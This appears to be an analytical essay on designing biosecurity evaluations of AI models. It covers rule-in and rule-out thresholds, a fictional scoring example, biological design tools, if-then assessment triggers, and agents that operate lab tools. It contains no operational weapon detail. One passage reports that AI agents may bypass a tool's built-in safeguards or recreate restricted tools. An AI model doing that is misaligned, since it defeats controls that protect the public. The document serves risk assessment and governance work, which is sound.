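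For each test, the developer should name the threat scenario, state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and say whether it chose those scores before running the test. The developer can withhold hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body and that body confirms this in the report.

Showing that a model lacks an ability takes a different test from showing that it has one. A low score rules an ability out only if the test is easier than the real task. For example, a model that can't answer multiple-choice questions about an experiment is unlikely to be able to guide someone through it. A high score on those questions is only weak evidence that it can. Ruling an ability in takes a test about as hard as the real task, and such tests are rare. For some years, developers could rule abilities out because models scored below human experts on the easier tests.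 Righetti notes in the METR post that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so these tests can no longer rule out much.

Choosing the criterion in advance matters because a single study can support several conclusions. Using Gupta and colleagues' results, a developer who chose the criterion afterwards could have reported four alarming domains based on the quality of the text, or only one by requiring high enough chances of both delivering the weapon and causing mass casualties.

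### One score under two scenarios

The following report entry is fictional. A developer gives its model 200 written questions about why ordinary laboratory experiments go wrong, and the model answers 140 (70 per cent) correctly. Allowing for chance, its true score is probably between 64 and 76 per cent. Before the test, the developer set every row of the table except the last.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
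|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Three people without laboratory training | Ten trained biologists who lack one specialist |
| Ability of concern | Advice that replaces basic training | Advice that replaces the specialist |
| Human comparison | Untrained people with internet search score 45% | Trained biologists with internet search score 80% |
| Rules concern out | Below 45% | Below 80% |
| Calls for more testing | 45% or above | 80% or above |
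| Conclusion from a score of 70% | Not ruled out, so run a trial with beginners | Ruled out |

The scenario with the stronger attacker leads to the more reassuring conclusion, because the model can help trained biologists only by offering something they don't already have. A developer that reported only the second scenario, as the worst case, would miss the reason for concern in the first.

The conclusion about the trained team may also be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions cover the missing specialist's subject. The model could have reached its total of 140 by answering 38 of those and 102 of the other 160 correctly. The biologists could have reached their 80 per cent by answering 20 of the 40 and 140 of the rest correctly. On the one subject where the team needs help, the model would then have scored 95 per cent and the team 50. Ackerman and colleagues also worried that totals can hide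 a model's strengths.

STREAM might not reveal this mistake. McCaslin and colleagues designed it to judge how well a developer reports its tests, not whether the tests are sound or the model is safe, so a clearly written entry can earn full marks and still reach the wrong conclusion. A reader would need the scores for each subject to find the error in this one.

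## Choosing scenarios for biological design tools and AI agents

Written questions and laboratory trials with beginners are suited to testing chatbots, but are much less useful for testing biological design tools. These tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Many biological design tools can't answer questions in ordinary language, and using them well usually takes training.

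*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries. Analysts looked closely at 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5 per cent of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source.

### A scenario without a known agent

The Boston assessors could estimate the size of an outbreak because they started from 13 known agents. A design tool might contribute to an agent that doesn't exist yet and so has no past outbreaks to study. Suppose an analyst can say only that its R0 would be between 0.8 and 3. At 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one case has five cases in total on average. At 3, an outbreak that takes hold infects about 94 per cent of the population if nobody responds. If the analyst used the second figure as the worst case, it would reflect only the top of a guessed range.

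The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) suggests that a newly created virus may evolve chaotically, with tiny initial differences leading to very different results. If so, even the best AI tools might not be able to predict its effects. An attacker would face the same uncertainty and would have to test a design to find out what it does.

### Capabilities of concern

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, propose that evaluators ask whether a model has certain abilities that could contribute to serious harm, whichever organism is involved, instead of starting from named biological agents. Biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous product may not match any species on a list. A list can also lead people to assume that anything missing from it is safe. Pannu and colleagues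 still consider lists useful for controlling who may hold the organisms.

Pannu and colleagues took their categories of capabilities from a 2024 US government policy on risky biological research rather than from imagined attacks. The policy drew on years of debate among scientists and officials. It listed nine experimental outcomes that called for review, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or making medicines less effective against it. A separate category covered agents that could cause a pandemic. For each outcome, Pannu and colleagues listed AI abilities that might help to produce it. Only one of their examples had been fully achieved and confirmed in a laboratory by then, so the list mostly describes what future tools might do.

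The White House replaced the policy in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The new policy covers plans to make a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including work on design models, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. The scientific reasons for the categories haven't changed, but evaluators who use them can no longer cite a policy in force.

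### Why pandemics come first

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to begin with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, or something similar in animals, plants or the environment, partly because nobody can test a model for every possible misuse. They also argue that toxins and agents that don't spread between people can harm large groups, but that the harm is self-limiting. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety pays more attention to smaller, more common accidents.

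This order is based on severity and ignores probability, so a very unlikely pandemic comes before a much more likely poisoning, even if the poisoning has the higher expected toll. The order is easier to defend when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Pannu and colleagues do say that the other capabilities deserve testing too.

Choosing a capability to test also leaves the attacker undefined. Suppose a tool for designing useful enzymes raises the share of designs that work from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. A company that can test 100 designs a month would have waited ten months on average for a success and now gets five a month. A student who can test one design a month would have waited 83 years and now waits 20 months. The tool has the same score in both cases, but it saves the company some time and makes success feasible for the student. Pannu and colleagues advise evaluators to assess capabilities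 rather than specific threat scenarios, but someone still has to decide which users to worry about before interpreting the score.

### What evaluators should settle before testing

Pannu and colleagues ask evaluators to decide in advance how much of a capability is unacceptable and what happens if a model exceeds that level. The response might be to restrict access, remove dangerous information from the model, or have the government weigh the model's risks against its benefits. They want developers to disclose these requirements before training and testing. Doing so would avoid Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic, that nobody knew what result would have changed the decision. However, Pannu and colleagues don't propose numerical thresholds.

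They also want tests that fit the type of model. A question bank works for a chatbot but not for a model that produces genetic sequences. Confirming that a dangerous design works would mean making it, which could cause an accident, so they recommend harmless proxy tasks. But an evaluator can't safely check whether success at the proxy predicts success at the real task.

The published version of a tool may also be the wrong one to test. The developers of Evo 2, a large model of genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a later study that recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. As with gpt-oss, an evaluator who tested only the released version would have missed this.

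### What tools could do in 2025

The National Academies committee, sponsored by the US Department of Defense, asked what existing tools added at each stage of biological design. The National Academies summary gives the committee's three judgements.

| Possible misuse | Judgement in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other single molecules | Possible, but the harm would probably stay local |
| Modifying an existing agent to cause worse disease | Tools may predict some specific features, but poor data and biological complexity limit them |
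| Designing a new virus | Beyond every available tool, with no known dataset on which to train one |

The tools were therefore weakest at the tasks that could do the most harm. An evaluator who followed Pannu and colleagues and tested for pandemic capabilities first would have got mostly negative results in 2025. Pannu and colleagues would consider those results useful, but testing in this order could delay the evaluation of toxin design, which already worked.

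The main reason for the limits was a lack of data. AlphaFold learnt from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. By 2024, scientists had collected more than 15 million genome sequences of the Covid-19 virus, but had measured how the virus behaved for only a small fraction of them. Without such measurements, a model can't learn which sequences produce which effects. The committee also stressed that somebody has to make and test a design, and that the tools don't necessarily make this easier.

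### Conditions for revising a worst case

A fixed worst case would have been a poor choice at that point. Evaluators who settled on a toxin might have found their scenario too mild within a few years, while those who settled on a newly designed pandemic virus would have been guarding against something no tool could then do.

The National Academies recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute use an "if-then" strategy instead. Officials name an observable development and the assessment it should trigger. For instance, if researchers establish clear links between viruses' genetic sequences and the severity of disease, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity. If developers produce a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk of its use in weapons.

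Under the if-then strategy, officials limit the worst case to what current evidence supports and specify in advance what evidence would make them extend it. The British list of "risks under review" had a similar purpose, but officials used it to reconsider risks they had set aside rather than to set such conditions in advance.

The committee put data first because a large, reliable dataset usually has to exist before anyone can train a capable model. Suppose developers need 12 months to turn a new dataset into a model, and an assessment takes six. Officials who start when the dataset appears will finish six months before the model is ready, but if they wait for the model, they will finish six months after it appears, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. This early warning fails if a company collects the data privately or a new method needs much less of it.

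Unlike Pannu and colleagues, the National Academies wanted the assessments to include realistic threat models, covering how usable the technology is, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what attackers would need, and how well society could limit the harm. A development in the data or tools prompts the assessment, and assessors then need the threat model to judge what the development means.

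### How the 2025 judgements have held up

The judgement about new viruses soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which reported that AI models had written complete genomes for working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. When Science published the study in August 2026, The New York Times (2026) called it the first time scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses. CAS, a scientific information service, reports that 16 of the nearly 300 designs the researchers built were viable.

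So the statement that no tool could design a virus is out of date, at least for very simple viruses. The researchers based their designs on a known bacteriophage, and later work found that viable designs stayed close to known sequences. The committee's broader conclusion, that AI tools could not be used to create a new agent with epidemic potential, still seems to hold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, written in September 2026, found no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed in a laboratory.

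It is less clear whether the result meets the National Academies' condition, which was a model that could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate. These viruses replicate, but only about 5 per cent of the designs worked. The committee set no success rate, so officials might disagree about whether that is predictable enough.

The committee's point about making and testing designs has received more support. CAS concludes that building and testing are now a bigger obstacle than computing, because the number of designs that researchers must try rises steeply with the length of the genome. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, agrees that physical obstacles still matter but thinks they are weakening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes one laboratory check in which a robot following a language model's instructions assembled DNA correctly.

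Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, say that AI agents and automated laboratories have moved from prospects to early demonstrations since the report. Luhachack and Berger work for the National Academies, so this is more an internal update than an independent check. The paper adds a third step to the if-then strategy, specifying the control to adopt. For example, if an agent can turn a broad biological goal into a series of computer and laboratory tasks, evaluators should find out whether it only suggests steps or can also order materials and run instruments. The developer might then require a person to approve each outside action. Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions have no validated thresholds.

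### Language models that operate biological tools

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out a series of steps, such as searching the web or running another program. If an agent can run a design tool, the user may need less training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven language models for this ability.

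The researchers first asked seven models to choose a suitable tool for a task. Many scored at or near 80 per cent when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which function it needed. The researchers then had the models operate two tools on simple exercises. The models could do this, but most did so inconsistently, and many failures came from mishandling data or losing track of the task when working alone.

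Closed models often refused questions that involved some risk, so part of their lower score on the realistic projects reflects safeguards rather than ability. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly every question also scored lower on those projects.

Giving the models more biological detail didn't reliably improve their results. Lee and colleagues infer that even a knowledgeable user may struggle to predict which information will help. This complicates the choice of attacker, since the person who knows the most biology may not get the most from an agent. The exercises cover only the early stages of using a tool, and Lee and colleagues present them as a reason for more targeted tests, not as evidence that an agent could design a weapon.

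### Why two separate worst cases can miss a third

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a tool may together have abilities that don't appear when evaluators test each alone. It distinguishes two possible effects: letting more people use existing capabilities, and letting experts do things that nobody could do before. It also considers AI systems that carry out parts of the work with little human involvement, so that a user's skill no longer limits what can be done. The brief relies largely on expert opinion and cites the RAND study for what agents can already do.

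A simplified example shows how the first effect undermines separate assessments. Suppose 1,000 people worldwide have the training to run a certain biological design tool, so its evaluators assume an expert user as their worst case. A million beginners can use a chatbot that explains known biological agents but can't design anything, so its evaluators assume a beginner working with a known biological agent. If the chatbot becomes an AI agent that runs the design tool correctly three times in ten, about 300,000 beginners could get a usable design on their first try. Neither assessment considered a beginner with a new design. Most of these beginners would still have no laboratory, so the number of capable attackers would grow far less than the number of people with designs.

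Using the more severe of the two original scenarios as a bounding scenario, as the Boston assessors did with the earthquake, wouldn't solve this. A scenario in which an expert uses the tool doesn't cover a beginner using the agent, because combining the tool with the agent removes the obstacle that kept the number of users small.

Combining AI agents with biological design tools can also weaken defences. The Frontier Model Forum says that agents may bypass a tool's built-in safeguards or recreate part of a restricted tool from published papers. An evaluator who assumed only approved users could reach a tool would then have to revise that assumption, even if the tool's developer had changed nothing.

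Evaluators can't feasibly test every combination of model and tool. Seven language models and 1,107 tools make 7,749 pairs, before counting agents that use several tools at once. Luhachack and colleagues suggest looking at what an agent is connected to, since an agent without tools may need only ordinary guidance while one linked to a remotely operated laboratory may need formal controls. An evaluator could apply the if-then strategy by reopening an assessment whenever a model gains access to a new tool or laboratory.

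### Caution and the cost to research

The case for acting early is strongest for a new contagious agent, because doctors would know nothing about it when it appeared and the response would start late. According to Common Dreams, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, two of Pannu's co-authors, argued in Science that AI can now compose viral genomes but that the rules to guide this safely don't exist.

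The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were often sceptical about both the near-term risks and benefits of biological AI tools, though many expected their views to change. The Congressional Research Service also notes that AI-generated designs may not work. Restrictions based on abilities that tools might acquire later would affect researchers now.

The developers of AlphaFold 3 had planned to block its use for designing certain viral sequences, and the block initially shut out experts working on a vaccine against mpox, who got access after several weeks. The National Academies used the case to show how hard it is to detect misuse from the way people use a tool, and warned against confusing what a tool can do with what its user intends.

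Even an accurate filter would block mostly legitimate users, because they far outnumber attackers. If 10,000 researchers and five attackers use a tool, a filter that stops four of the attackers and 2 per cent of the researchers would block 200 researchers. That may be justified if the tool could contribute to a pandemic, but may not be if the worst result is a toxin that many people could already make.

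The objection is much weaker against an assessment than against a restriction. An unnecessary restriction can delay a vaccine, while an unnecessary assessment takes up some evaluators' time, although a university group that gives its tool away may struggle to pay for one. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for an assessment, and most of the National Academies' examples trigger only further study. However, an assessment acts as a temporary restriction when a developer is about to publish a tool's weights and has to wait for the result.
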